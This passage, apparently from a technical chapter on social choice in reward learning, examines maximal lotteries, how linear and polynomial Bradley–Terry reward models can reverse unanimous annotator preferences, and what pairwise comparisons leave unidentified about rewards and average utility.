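A response can belong to the Smith set even when every annotator prefers another response to it. Suppose three annotators rank four responses BCDA, CDAB and ABCD. A majority prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, so the Smith set contains all four, including D, although every annotator prefers C to D. Pareto efficiency therefore has to remain a separate requirement, and in this example it is the only one that excludes any rankings.

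### Maximal lotteries

Another response to a cycle is to stop looking for a single best answer and choose among several at random. Let M(a, b) be the number of annotators who prefer a to b minus the number who prefer b to a. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution π over the responses such that, for every other distribution π′,

Σ π(a) π′(b) M(a, b) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all pairs of responses a and b. If we draw one response from each distribution, π's response has at least as many supporters as its rival on average.

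A maximal lottery exists for every finite set of responses. Suppose two players each choose a response, and the second pays the first the margin M(a, b). John von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that this game has a value v, and that the first player has a random strategy that earns at least v on average against any opponent. Exchanging the players' roles changes the sign of every payment, so v = −v and the value is zero. The first player's optimal strategy therefore never loses on average, which is the definition of a maximal lottery. Linear programming can find a maximal lottery efficiently.

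Suppose 55% of annotators prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 65% prefer C to A, giving margins of 10, 20 and 30 percentage points. In a cycle of three, each response receives a probability proportional to the margin between the other two, so A gets 1/3, B gets 1/2 and C gets 1/6. Against A, for example, B loses by 10 points half the time and C wins by 30 points a sixth of the time, so the average margin is zero.

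Liu and colleagues prove that, with no ties, a maximal lottery gives no probability to responses outside the Smith set. It can also give none to some responses inside the set. In the example where everyone prefers C to D, it gives A, B and C one third each and D nothing. When there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always chooses it. Maximal lotteries also have a guarantee on average welfare, which belongs with the discussion of distortion.

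Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that Nash learning from human feedback, a method in which two language models compete to produce the response people prefer, trains a model towards a maximal lottery. They tested a method of this kind on copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, with 2,048 simulated comparisons per population. For the cycle of Ana, Bob and Carla, the resulting model chose each colour about a third of the time, while the model trained by RLHF almost always answered green. All three colours have the same Borda count, so chance differences in the fitted rewards determined the RLHF model's answer.

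A developer who adopts a lottery gives up scoring each response separately, because a lottery is not a reward function. Liu and colleagues think a lottery can benefit minorities, because when there is no Condorcet winner and there are no ties, it must spread its probability over at least three responses. But their argument holds only if Condorcet winners are rare. If majority preferences form cycles as rarely among annotators as among voters, there will usually be a Condorcet winner, and the lottery will choose it every time, even if 49% of people prefer something else.

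## Restricted reward models that fail even these axioms

An axiom that permits many rankings is still worth testing if standard methods violate it. An unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit never violates Pareto efficiency, but Ge and colleagues proved that a fit with shared parameters can rank one response above another that every annotator prefers.

### The rankings a linear reward can produce

Ge and colleagues call their model linear social choice. Each response has d numerical features, x, and its reward is the weighted sum θ·x, with the same weights θ for every response. Each annotator ranks responses by a weighted sum of the same features, using their own weights. This matches a reward model that keeps a language model's internal representation fixed and trains only a final layer. Halpern and colleagues caution that many developers train the representation too, so the linear model is a convenient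 special case.

With one feature, such as length, a linear reward can only rise or fall with that feature. Nasipuri and colleagues give the example of three responses on a line, for which a linear reward can produce only 2 of the 6 rankings. With two features, any two responses swap places twice as θ turns through a full circle, so a linear reward can produce at most m(m − 1) rankings of m responses. That is 12 of the 24 possible rankings for four responses and 90 of 3,628,800 for ten.

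In general, the weights that tie two given responses form a hyperplane, a flat boundary through the origin with one dimension fewer than the space. N such hyperplanes cut d-dimensional space into at most

R(N, d) = 2 [C(N − 1, 0) + C(N − 1, 1) + … + C(N − 1, d − 1)]

regions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. All the weights inside one region give the same ranking. There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs of responses, so the number of possible rankings is at most m^O(d), meaning m raised to a power proportional to d, while m! grows much faster. For 100 responses with ten features, the bound is about 10²⁸ rankings out of 10¹⁵⁸.

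The limit disappears when there are few responses. Nasipuri and colleagues prove that a linear reward with d features can produce every ranking of up to d + 1 responses if the responses' feature vectors are in general position (no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on). A model with 768 features can therefore put four such responses to one prompt in any order, but it has to use the same weights for thousands of other prompts.

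This restriction can make Condorcet consistency impossible to satisfy. Suppose two features place three responses at the corners of an equilateral triangle and a fourth, compromise response at its centre. Three annotators each have weights that point from the centre towards a different corner, so each ranks that corner first and the compromise second. The compromise therefore beats every corner by two votes to one and is the Condorcet winner. But its features are the average of the corners' features, so its reward is the average of their rewards and can never exceed all three.

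Pareto efficiency is always possible in this model, since a reward that copies any one annotator's weights satisfies it. So when a linear fit violates Pareto efficiency, some other linear reward satisfies it but has a higher loss.

### How the fit reverses a unanimous preference

Hollender and Kraiczy explain the failure with a small example with only one annotator. The annotator's weights are (0.5, 1), and the responses have features A = (1, 0), B = (0, 0) and C = (−0.1, 0.1). The annotator's scores for A, B and C are 0.5, 0 and 0.05, so the ranking is A, C, B. When a Bradley–Terry reward is fitted to this ranking with θ required to have length 1, the loss is lowest at about θ = (0.998, 0.055). This gives A a reward of 1.00, B a reward of 0 and C a reward of −0.09, so B ranks above C even though the only annotator prefers C.

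Hollender and Kraiczy compare the fixed length to a budget. To rank C above B, the second weight must be larger than the first, which cuts A's lead over each of the others to 0.71 at most. A lead of 0.71 would raise the loss on A's two comparisons by about 0.20 and lower the loss on the comparison between B and C by only about 0.05. B and C have such similar features that their comparison has little influence on the fit.

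Without the length requirement, we could multiply the annotator's own weights by an ever larger number and fit the ranking perfectly. Disagreement brings the limit back. If some annotators prefer A to B and others prefer B to A, the loss contains both

log(1 + exp(−θ·(A − B))) and log(1 + exp(θ·(A − B))),

and one of these terms becomes large whenever the gap between A and B does. Annotators who disagree about enough pairs therefore keep the weights small, even though nobody set a limit.

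The next example has no length requirement. It uses the same kind of construction as Hollender and Kraiczy's proof, with illustrative numbers. Two annotators judge responses only by helpfulness and a third only by harmlessness, both scored from 0 to 100.

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Borda count | Fitted linear reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 85 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Q | 15 | 80 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
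| R | 10 | 95 | 0.22 | 0 |
| S | 11 | 96 | 0.56 | −0.05 |

S is slightly more helpful and slightly more harmless than R, so all three annotators prefer it to R. They disagree about the other five pairs. The Bradley–Terry fit gives helpfulness a weight of −0.025 and harmlessness a weight of −0.029. With these weights, S ranks last, and improving a response on either quality lowers its reward, even though each annotator values one of the qualities and doesn't object to the other.

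In each of the five disputed pairs, two thirds of the annotators prefer the more helpful response, so the loss is lowest when that response has a moderate lead. Helpfulness alone can't produce such leads because P is 70 points ahead of Q, while Q is only 5 points ahead of R. Any weight that gives P a moderate lead leaves Q almost level with R. A negative weight on harmlessness raises Q further above R, and a negative weight on helpfulness then stops P from getting too far ahead. The fit's loss per annotator on the disputed pairs is about 0.06 lower than that of the best reward based on helpfulness alone. Its loss on R and S is only about 0.03 higher, because the two responses differ by just one point on each scale. Halpern and colleagues describe such a unanimous pair as lying in a weak direction, meaning that few comparisons point that way or the differences in features are too small to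 affect the loss much.

The fit also fails pairwise majority consistency. Two of the three annotators rank the responses P, Q, S, R, and a linear reward that weights only helpfulness would give the same ranking.

Ge and colleagues' theorem covers every convex loss that meets two conditions. The loss must never decrease as the rejected response's reward rises relative to the chosen one's, and it must be lower for some lead of the chosen response than at a tie. The common Bradley–Terry and hinge losses both qualify. In the proof, every annotator ranks all six responses, so missing labels do not cause the failure. Nasipuri and colleagues found an incorrect weight vector in the proof, but they say that correcting it establishes the theorem.

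For an unrestricted reward, replacing the votes on each pair with the majority's choice was enough to satisfy all the axioms on complete rankings. Ge and colleagues show that for linear rewards this restores pairwise majority consistency, but every method that uses majority labels alone can still violate Pareto efficiency. When no linear reward can produce the majority ranking, the method has to reverse the majority's choice on at least one pair. Majority labels are the same for a unanimous preference as for a three-to-two one, so the method may reverse a unanimous preference.

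### Polynomials and small neural networks

Hollender and Kraiczy proved that the Bradley–Terry fit can violate both Pareto efficiency and pairwise majority consistency even when the annotators are linear and the reward is a more flexible polynomial of any fixed degree. Three annotators and two features are enough, as in the example above.

For degree k, the proof uses k(k + 1) + 2 responses, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. Two of them are near-copies, and every annotator prefers the same one. The proof places the other responses so that only one polynomial of degree k or less gives them the rewards that minimise the loss. That polynomial is −x − y, where x and y are the two features, so all its higher-degree terms are zero. Its value falls as either feature rises, and it gives the lower reward to the near-copy that everyone prefers.

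They extend the violation of Pareto efficiency to neural networks with one hidden layer, for any fixed width of at least two and a suitable limit on the size of the parameters. The number of responses in the proof grows with the cube of the width. They conjecture that the violation also occurs in deeper networks and transformers of fixed size.

Each of these theorems fixes the model first, then constructs responses on which it fails. If we fix the responses first, a polynomial of high enough degree can give each one any score, so the fit follows the Borda count again and orders unanimous pairs correctly. The theorems therefore show that a flexible reward model isn't guaranteed to be Pareto efficient, but not how often one fails. Unlimited flexibility isn't an attractive remedy, because we have little reason to expect a model that can give every response in its data an arbitrary score to score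 new responses sensibly.

### Changing the method or the data

Ge and colleagues propose a method that satisfies both axioms. It fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the responses that some linear reward could put there without reversing a preference all annotators share, and picks the one with the most majority wins. Checking each response means solving one linear program, which computers do efficiently, and ranking m responses takes on the order of m² of these checks. The method assumes that a linear reward could produce each annotator's ranking, which guarantees that a suitable reward exists. Ge and colleagues present the method as a theoretical result and did not set out to outperform existing training methods.

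Hollender and Kraiczy keep the standard loss and change the data. The direction of the difference between two responses' features determines who prefers which response, and its length affects how much the pair matters to the loss. The linear fit satisfies Pareto efficiency if these differences cover all directions equally and have the same length, and if at least two annotators' reward vectors point in different directions.

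The proof relies on symmetry. With perfectly even data, an annotator's loss depends only on the length of θ and its angle to that annotator's weights, and a smaller angle means a lower loss. Suppose θ reversed a direction that everyone prefers. We could then turn θ towards that direction, without changing its length, so that its angle to every annotator's weights shrinks. That would lower everyone's loss, so θ could not have been the minimum.

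A developer can easily make the lengths equal by dividing each difference by its length before computing the loss. Hollender and Kraiczy also show that without this step, the guarantee can fail when comparisons in some directions are longer than in others. Covering the directions evenly is harder and may require reweighting the data or collecting more. Nobody yet knows how much data would be enough, since the theorem assumes an infinite amount.

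Even ideal data does not restore pairwise majority consistency, and Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that a reward model should satisfy it. If 51% of annotators share one set of weights and 49% share another, the axiom requires the reward to adopt the first set entirely. If two annotators in a hundred then move from the first group to the second, the reward must switch completely to the second set. A developer may reasonably prefer a compromise between the two.

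### A test on 500 Habermas Machine questions

Nasipuri and colleagues supply the main evidence from real rankings. They let each response's reward depart from the linear formula by a correction, called slack:

r(c) = θ·x_c + ε_c.

A linear program then finds the weights and corrections that satisfy

θ·(x_a − x_b) + ε_a − ε_b ≥ η

for every pair that the reward must order with a above b, where η is a small positive margin, while keeping the total size of the corrections as low as possible. The pairs include all the unanimous ones, and all the majority preferences except those dropped to break cycles. The corrected rewards satisfy Pareto efficiency and both majority axioms on any profile, even when the annotators' rankings are not linear.

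However, the corrections exist only for responses in the data, so only θ can score new responses. The weights that minimize the total correction don't always order the most pairs correctly. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the linear program for each pair on which θ alone falls short of the margin, and this version did best in their main test.

In their test on 500 Habermas Machine questions, they used a general-purpose text model to turn each statement into 768 features, then counted the pairs that each method's linear part reversed. Their best method reversed 0.44% of unanimous pairs and 1.72% of the other majority pairs, compared with the 2.24% and 22.71% given earlier for the Bradley–Terry fit. In a sample with roughly 750 unanimous pairs, their best method would reverse about 3 and the Bradley–Terry fit about 17.

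Nasipuri and colleagues describe no held-out questions, and they counted reversals on the same pairs they had fitted. This matters because 768 weights can memorise a lot. Four statements give three independent differences, so if the differences are also independent across questions, a linear reward can reproduce any rankings of 256 questions, including random ones. The test had fewer than twice that many. Nasipuri and colleagues also repeated it with fewer features:

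| Features | Unanimous pairs reversed: Bradley–Terry | Unanimous pairs reversed: penalised program | Other majority pairs reversed: Bradley–Terry | Other majority pairs reversed: penalised program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8.34% | 9.26% | 31.40% | 28.17% |
| 200 | 6.70% | 8.44% | 30.20% | 26.61% |
| 500 | 3.34% | 5.07% | 26.35% | 16.12% |
| 768 | 2.24% | 0.44% | 22.71% | 1.72% |

With 150 features, the new method is only slightly better on majority pairs and slightly worse on unanimous ones. Its large advantage appears when there are enough weights to memorise most of the rankings. We therefore can't conclude that it would order new statements better than a Bradley–Terry fit.

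The result shows that a linear reward could violate very few of the constraints on these questions, and that the Bradley–Terry fit violated many more of them than that. Some of the violations may come from how it was trained, since Nasipuri and colleagues kept every weight between −1 and 1 and stopped the optimiser after at most 100 iterations. Even so, the fitted reward contradicted all five people on some pairs, so Pareto efficiency was enough to rule it out on this data.

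### When Pareto efficiency is vacuous for every possible response

A reward model also has to score responses that nobody has compared, so Hollender and Kraiczy extend Pareto efficiency to the whole feature space. If the annotators' weights are v₁, …, vₙ, a reward θ satisfies the extended axiom when θ·x > 0 for every direction x with vᵢ·x > 0 for all i. They note that the axiom holds trivially if no direction is unanimous. Two standard theorems, which they don't use for this purpose, show when that happens and how much the axiom excludes otherwise.

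Farkas's lemma concerns systems of linear inequalities. It states that either θ is a combination

θ = λ₁v₁ + … + λₙvₙ with every λᵢ ≥ 0,

or there is a direction y with vᵢ·y ≥ 0 for all i and θ·y < 0. Suppose some direction x is unanimous. If θ is not such a combination, take the y from the lemma and add a small multiple of x. Every annotator now strictly prefers the resulting direction, but the reward still falls along it, so θ violates the axiom. Conversely, if θ is such a combination and the λᵢ are not all zero, θ·x is a sum of terms that are never negative and at least one of which is positive. The admissible weights are therefore exactly the non-negative combinations of the annotators' weights, excluding zero. Geometrically, they form a cone.

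For the annotators who judge by helpfulness and harmlessness, the cone contains every reward that gives neither quality a negative weight. These rewards make up a quarter of all directions, and the fitted weights of −0.025 and −0.029 point almost exactly opposite the cone's center. The cone also contains the reward that ignores harmlessness, so Sen's objection still applies.

With a few written principles and many features, the cone is extremely thin. Three principles in a space of 768 features span at most three dimensions, so a reward that gives even a small weight to something irrelevant to all three, such as length, falls outside the cone. Some conceivable response would then be slightly better than another by every principle but get a lower reward because it is much longer. Hollender and Kraiczy consider the axiom most pressing for principles. They add that language models appear to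 represent some concepts as directions in their feature space, which makes linear preferences more plausible for principles than for people. And if a response is less helpful and more toxic than another, no trade-off between those two principles can justify giving it a higher reward.

At the other extreme, the annotators' weights may positively span the space, meaning their non-negative combinations include every possible θ. No direction is then preferred by every annotator, so every reward passes. In a space with two features, three annotators whose weights point 120 degrees apart are enough. Two annotators with exactly opposite weights also rule out unanimity, whatever the number of features, because each rejects every direction the other prefers.

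For annotators with random weights, a theorem published by James Wendel in 1962 gives the probability that a unanimous direction exists. Suppose each annotator's weights come independently from a distribution in which v and −v are equally likely, and no special alignments occur. The n hyperplanes at right angles to the annotators' weights cut the space into R(n, d) regions. Within each region, the same annotators favour every direction. There are 2ⁿ ways to divide the annotators into those in favour and those against, and by symmetry each is equally likely to be among the divisions that occur. The probability that some direction has everyone in favour is therefore

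R(n, d)/2ⁿ = [C(n − 1, 0) + … + C(n − 1, d − 1)] / 2^(n−1).

This is also the probability of getting fewer than d heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. It equals 1 when there are no more annotators than features, and one half when there are twice as many annotators as features.

The same formula gives the probability that a reward with random weights θ violates the axiom. By Farkas's lemma, θ violates it when some direction has a positive inner product with all of v₁, …, vₙ and −θ, so we just replace n with n + 1. The table shows both probabilities for ten features.

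| Annotators | A unanimous direction exists | A random reward violates the axiom |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 99.9% |
| 15 | 91% | 85% |
| 20 | 50% | 41% |
| 25 | 15% | 11% |
| 30 | 3% | 2% |

With ten annotators, almost any reward chosen without regard to their preferences would fail. With 30, almost any reward would pass.

Whether a unanimous direction exists depends heavily on how many features affect people's preferences. For 40 independent annotators, about as many as OpenAI hired for InstructGPT, one is certain to exist if their weights vary freely over 768 features. If their preferences depend on only five qualities, the chance is about one in six million. Even when a unanimous direction exists, there may be no two real responses that differ along it. If each of the 40 were equally likely to prefer either response in a pair, independently of the others, they would all agree on average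 once in 550 billion comparisons.

Real annotators' preferences are correlated, which keeps unanimity possible in much larger groups. If everyone gives accuracy a positive weight, then making a response more accurate without changing anything else improves it for all of them, however many there are. Suppose each annotator's weight on accuracy is drawn independently from a normal distribution whose mean is three times its standard deviation. The chance that 100 annotators all have positive weights is then about 87%. If their weights on ten features were instead random and symmetric around zero, the chance that any change to those features would be an improvement for all 100 is practically zero.

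## What pairwise comparisons leave unidentified

Pairwise comparisons lack the information to settle some questions about the reward, even with an unrestricted reward model and unlimited labels. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) treats a data source as a function f from rewards to data. If f(r₁) = f(r₂) for two different rewards, we can't distinguish them however much data we collect, and the reward is only partially identifiable from that source.

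Several different rewards can fit the same pairwise comparisons, which is harmless when they all lead to the same outcome. For example, adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the comparisons nor the ideal result of training, because both depend only on differences in reward. Other ambiguities affect which response a language model learns to produce.

### Responses that annotators never compared

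The loss has no term for a response that nobody compared, so an unrestricted reward model can give it any score. If labels fix the order of four of ten responses and annotators never saw the other six, 10!/4! = 151,200 rankings fit the data equally well.

In practice, the design of the reward model determines what the comparisons leave open. Suppose a linear reward has one weight for accuracy and one for length, and in every compared pair the more accurate response was also longer by the same amount. The labels then determine only the sum of the two weights. If that sum is 1, weights of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, −1) all fit, but (0, 1) ranks a long, inaccurate response above a short, accurate one, while the other two do the reverse. Gradient descent that starts from zero would settle on (½, ½) and score the two responses equally. Accuracy and length differ by the same amount in every compared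 pair, so each step changes both weights equally.

Skalse and colleagues point out that a similar problem arises when a developer learns a reward in one environment and uses it in a very different one. In the new environment, the reward depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, its tendency to pick some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. The same problem can arise while training a language model if the model drifts towards responses unlike any that annotators compared.

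### Groups of responses with no comparison between them

Suppose annotators compare A with B and C with D, but never compare responses across the two pairs. With unlimited labels, A beats B 73% of the time and C beats D 73% of the time, so the Bradley–Terry model gives each pair a reward gap of 1. We can add any constant to the rewards of both C and D without changing the loss. As we increase that constant, the ranking changes from ABCD to ACBD, then CADB, and finally CDAB.

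A small penalty on large rewards would make the rewards in each pair average zero. A would then get the same reward as C, and B the same as D, even if C and D came from a much better language model.

If the comparisons split the responses into g groups with no comparisons between them, they leave g − 1 offsets between the groups undetermined. Eight comparisons can link nine responses, but eight pairs picked at random from the 36 possible pairs would link all nine only 16% of the time. InstructGPT's contractors avoided this problem within each prompt by ranking every response they were shown.

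When annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, a constant can be added to every reward for that prompt without changing how well the rewards fit the comparisons. With 10,000 prompts, this leaves 9,999 offsets between prompts undetermined. These offsets don't affect the ideal result of training, but they would affect which responses a developer kept after discarding every response below a fixed reward.

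### What annotators' mistakes reveal

Suppose for now that all annotators share the same preferences. If they never make mistakes, every win rate is 0 or 1 and the labels determine only the order of the responses. Three responses with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 would produce the same data as three with rewards of 0, 1 and 100.

If annotators make mistakes as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the log-odds of each win rate equal the gap in reward, so the win rates determine the reward up to a constant. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons of complete action sequences likewise determine each sequence's total reward up to a constant. Noisy comparisons are more informative than perfect ones under this model because people make fewer mistakes when the gap is larger, so their error rates indicate its size.

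The relative sizes of the inferred reward gaps depend heavily on the form of the noise. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 99% win rate implies a gap 4.6 times as large as a 73% win rate does. If the noise were normally distributed, the ratio would be 3.8.

Annotators who never make mistakes could still reveal the size of the gap between two rewards by choosing between gambles. If an annotator is indifferent between B and a gamble with a 30% chance of A and a 70% chance of C, then B's reward lies 30% of the way from C's to A's. Such answers determine the reward up to a constant and a choice of unit.

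Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how to infer a reward from someone's behaviour. They warn that any simple model of how people act on their preferences will be partly wrong and could lead to unsound conclusions. When the comparisons come from many annotators, the most obvious error is to assume they all share one reward.

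### Win rates don't determine average utility

Let uᵢ(a) be the utility of response a to annotator i. A link function F turns a gap in utility into a probability of choosing the better response, and in the Bradley–Terry model it is σ. The win rate in a population is then

w(a, b) = average of F(uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(b)) over all annotators i.

If the link function F were a straight line, F(t) = ½ + ct, the win rate would equal ½ plus c times the average utility gap, and we could solve for that average. Halpern and colleagues explain that for any other link function, two populations can have identical win rates but different average utilities, even with one prompt and two responses.

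Suppose a quarter of people prefer A by 10 units and three quarters prefer B by 0.69. The first group almost always chooses A and the second chooses it about one time in three, so each group adds about 25 percentage points to A's win rate. A therefore wins about half the comparisons, even though its average advantage is 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 0.69, or about 2 units.

| Population | Share of choices for A | Average advantage of A |
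|---|---|---|
| A quarter prefer A by 10, the rest prefer B by 0.69 | 50% | 2 |
| Everyone is indifferent | 50% | 0 |
| A quarter prefer B by 10, the rest prefer A by 0.69 | 50% | −2 |

A Bradley–Terry fit gives A and B the same reward in all three cases. The data don't even show which response has the higher average utility.

How tightly a win rate constrains A's average advantage depends on how strongly annotators can prefer one response over the other. If no annotator prefers either response by more than 1 unit, a 50% win rate puts the average between −0.02 and 0.02, because σ is nearly linear between −1 and 1. If preferences can be as strong as 10 units, the average can lie anywhere between −3.2 and 3.2. If there is no limit on their strength, the average can take any value.

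### Asking each annotator more than once

Asking each person the same question again provides more information. If people answer independently each time, with the same probabilities, half of an indifferent population would give the same answer twice, compared with two thirds of each of the other two populations in the table. Two answers per person are therefore enough to show that people disagree, but not which side has the stronger preferences.

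Three answers per person do distinguish the population where a quarter strongly prefer A from its mirror image. In the first, 28% of people would choose A all three times and 22% would choose B all three times, and in the second these figures are reversed. But someone who prefers A by 10 chooses B only about once in 22,000 answers, so we could hardly distinguish them from someone who prefers it by 1,000. If a quarter of the population had such a strong preference, changing it from 10 to 1,000 would raise A's average advantage by almost 250.

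Asking annotators about other responses can help more. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern et al., 2026) assumes that an annotator with weights θ gets utility θ·x from a response with features x. If the features of two responses differ by q, the annotator chooses the first when θ·q ≥ 0. The paper proves that one comparison per person is enough to identify the population's average weights, θ̄, if the comparisons cover all directions of q. A response's average utility is θ̄·x, so θ̄ also identifies the response with the highest average utility.

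The proof first averages over all directions q of length 1 for a single annotator, counting q itself when the annotator chooses the first response and zero otherwise. The directions are spread evenly, so by symmetry the average points along θ and equals cθ. The constant c depends only on the number of features, and is 1/π for two features. Averaging over annotators gives cθ̄, and dividing by c gives θ̄.

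With d features and T people, this estimate has a mean squared error of at most πd/T. If each person's weights have length 1, keeping the typical error to 0.1 under this bound would take about 3,000 people for ten features and about 240,000 for 768.

An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit with a linear reward finds the same direction from such data. If its weights are θ̂, then at the minimum of the loss

average of σ(θ̂·q) q = cθ̄,

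and by the same symmetry the left side points along θ̂. The standard method therefore ranks responses by average utility when all of these assumptions hold and θ̄ is not zero.

One comparison per person cannot show how widely preferences vary. If half the population has weights θ and the other half has −θ, every comparison splits people evenly, whatever θ is, so a population divided over humour would produce the same data as one divided over formality.

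Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Both have the same average utility, but Nash welfare, which multiplies utilities instead of adding them, favours the first. With only one comparison per person, a developer who wants to avoid very unequal results can't tell which response such a measure would favour.

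Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person identify the entire distribution of weights. One comparison per person determines the averages of odd powers of a weight, such as θ₁ and θ₁³, but not of even powers, such as θ₁². Two answers from the same person also determine the averages of even powers, because each even power is a product of two odd ones. One graded answer per person, which shows whether the preference exceeds a fixed strength, also identifies the distribution for almost any choice of that strength.

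The distribution is much easier to identify in principle than to estimate. For fourth-order moments with ten features, the upper bound on the number of people needed includes a factor of 10² if each person answers four questions, but 11¹⁴, or about 380 trillion, if each answers two. A better method might need far fewer people than these bounds suggest.

### Why the linear model can identify an average

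These results don't contradict the example of A and B, where the win rate didn't determine the sign of the average. One reason is that the linear model uses answers about many pairs to infer how strongly people feel about each one.

Suppose A is one unit longer than B but equally warm, and a quarter of people care only about length, with weights of (1, 0) for length and warmth. The other three quarters might care mostly about warmth and slightly prefer shorter responses, with weights of (−0.17, 0.98), or they might care only about brevity, with weights of (−1, 0). Either way, 25% of people choose A over B, but A's average advantage is 0.12 in the first case and −0.5 in the second. Asking people to compare B with a response that is longer and warmer by equal amounts would separate the two cases, because everyone would choose that response in the first case but only a quarter would in the second.

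Ge and colleagues assume that every annotator's weight vector has length 1. If an annotator never makes mistakes, doubling their weights wouldn't change any of their answers, so no comparison could confirm this assumption. If a quarter of the population cared ten times as much about everything as the rest, the answers would be the same, but a different response might have the highest average utility.

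The linear model therefore identifies an average only after we decide that everyone's preferences have the same overall strength. That decision goes further than anonymity, which allows a method to give more weight to people with stronger preferences. We could infer the strength of annotators' preferences from their mistakes, but only if we knew how each person's mistakes depended on that strength.

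### Three-way choices and response times

Asking people to choose the best of three responses also reveals more than pairwise comparisons. It would distinguish the two populations described earlier, which have identical win rates even though B is nobody's favourite in one and the favourite of half the people in the other. Halpern and colleagues report a result by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues that, under suitable assumptions about utilities, best-of-three choices identify preferences almost completely. Community Alignment already records similar choices.

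Halpern and colleagues add that the time an annotator takes to choose can indicate how strong a preference is. If people decide faster when they care more, choices of A would be faster on average than choices of B in the population where a quarter prefer A by 10. In an indifferent population, both choices would take equally long on average. Decision times are easy to record, but they also depend on the length of the responses and how fast each person reads.

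### When no reward fits the win rates

When no single reward can reproduce the win rates, the best fit depends on which pairs annotators compare, even with unlimited labels. In an earlier example, A won 60% of the vote against B and 60% against C, while B won 90% against C. The fit puts B first if annotators compare all three pairs equally often, but it puts A first and ties B with C if they compare only A with B and A with C.

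*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (June 2026) separates this problem from the limits of the model's internal representation of responses. Let p be a pair's true win rate, Δr its difference in reward, and p̃ the average win rate over all pairs that the representation cannot tell apart from it. If L* is the loss of a predictor that knows every win rate, then

L(r) − L* = average of D(p ‖ p̃) + average of D(p̃ ‖ σ(Δr)).

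Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as they differ more. The paper calls the first average the embedding loss, which comes from treating different responses as the same. It calls the second the agreement cost, which comes from win rates that the reward does not reproduce.

In the paper's example, three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next two thirds of the time. If the representation distinguishes all three, the best reward ties them, and the excess loss of 0.057 per comparison is all agreement cost. If it can't distinguish the first from the third, their average win rate against the second is one half. A tie fits that rate perfectly, so the agreement cost is zero and the same 0.057 is all embedding loss.

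In the paper's experiments, the agreement cost, which is one part of the misfit, grew as the representation became more detailed, while the embedding loss fell. Their total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. If a detailed representation keeps every distinction that a coarser one makes, it can reproduce any reward the coarser one allows, so the lowest achievable loss on the true win rates can't rise. A rising total would have to come from how the rewards were fitted, for example because gradient descent stopped short of the minimum. The experiments therefore don't show that ignoring differences between responses helps a reward fit people's preferences.

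The paper also studies repeated rounds of training. Each round fits a reward and then makes high-reward responses more common in the data. Neither part of the excess loss is guaranteed to shrink, and the process can settle only when every remaining response has the same reward. The total excess loss rose over ten rounds on synthetic data.

### How much of this ambiguity the axioms remove

If we apply the axioms only to the collected labels, they don't help rank responses that annotators never compared. In the example where annotators compared A with B and C with D, following the majority on both pairs leaves six possible rankings. The Bradley–Terry model leaves four, because it also uses the size of each majority.

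To see what the axioms say about average utility, we can return to the five annotators who ranked A, B, C and D. Their rankings are compatible with many different utilities, including these:

| Annotator's ranking | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABDC | 12 | 11 | 0 | 10 |
| BCAD | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| CADB | 6 | 0 | 7 | 5 |
| BACD | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| CBAD | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
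| Average | 3.68 | 2.36 | 1.52 | 3.00 |

The order by average utility is ADBC, which reverses two four-to-one majorities. We can produce any of the 12 orders that put A above D by changing the gaps within each annotator's ranking. The other 12 are impossible because everyone prefers A to D, so A must have the higher average.

Pareto efficiency leaves exactly the same 12 rankings, so it doesn't reduce the remaining ambiguity about average utility. Anonymity doesn't reduce it either. Condorcet consistency reduces the 12 to 3, and pairwise majority consistency reduces them to 1, but any of the 12 rankings they exclude could be the order by average utility. If average utility is the goal, the majority ranking, BCAD, does badly here, because it puts the two responses with the lowest averages at the top. We might still reasonably object to letting two people with strong preferences outweigh the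 other three.

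## The size of reward differences, which no ordinal axiom fixes

Even when the axioms allow only one ranking, such as BCAD in the earlier example, infinitely many reward functions produce it. The rewards for B, C, A and D could be 3, 2, 1 and 0, or 300, 2, 1 and 0.

If φ is strictly increasing, then φ(r(a)) > φ(r(b)) exactly when r(a) > r(b). Pareto efficiency and both majority axioms require only inequalities of this form, so φ(r) satisfies them whenever r does.

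Anonymity still holds too, because φ doesn't depend on which annotator gave which ranking. We can choose a different φ for every prompt, since the axioms only concern responses to the same prompt. Axioms that depend only on order are called ordinal.

### The same ranking can train very different models

In its second stage, RLHF looks for the policy π (the language model's probabilities for each response) that maximises

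average reward − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the starting policy and KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)) measures how far π has moved from it. A larger β means a weaker penalty. The solution is

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(βr(y)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, we can solve the formula for r and substitute it into the objective, which becomes (log Z − KL(π ‖ π*))/β. The KL term is never negative and is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the maximum.

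Suppose the starting model gives responses A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and β is 1. Three rewards that all rank C first, B second and A last have very different effects:

| Rewards of A, B and C | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 0, 0.1, 0.2 | 57% | 31% | 12% |
| 0, 1, 2 | 28% | 38% | 34% |
| 0, 1, 10 | 0.03% | 0.04% | 99.9% |

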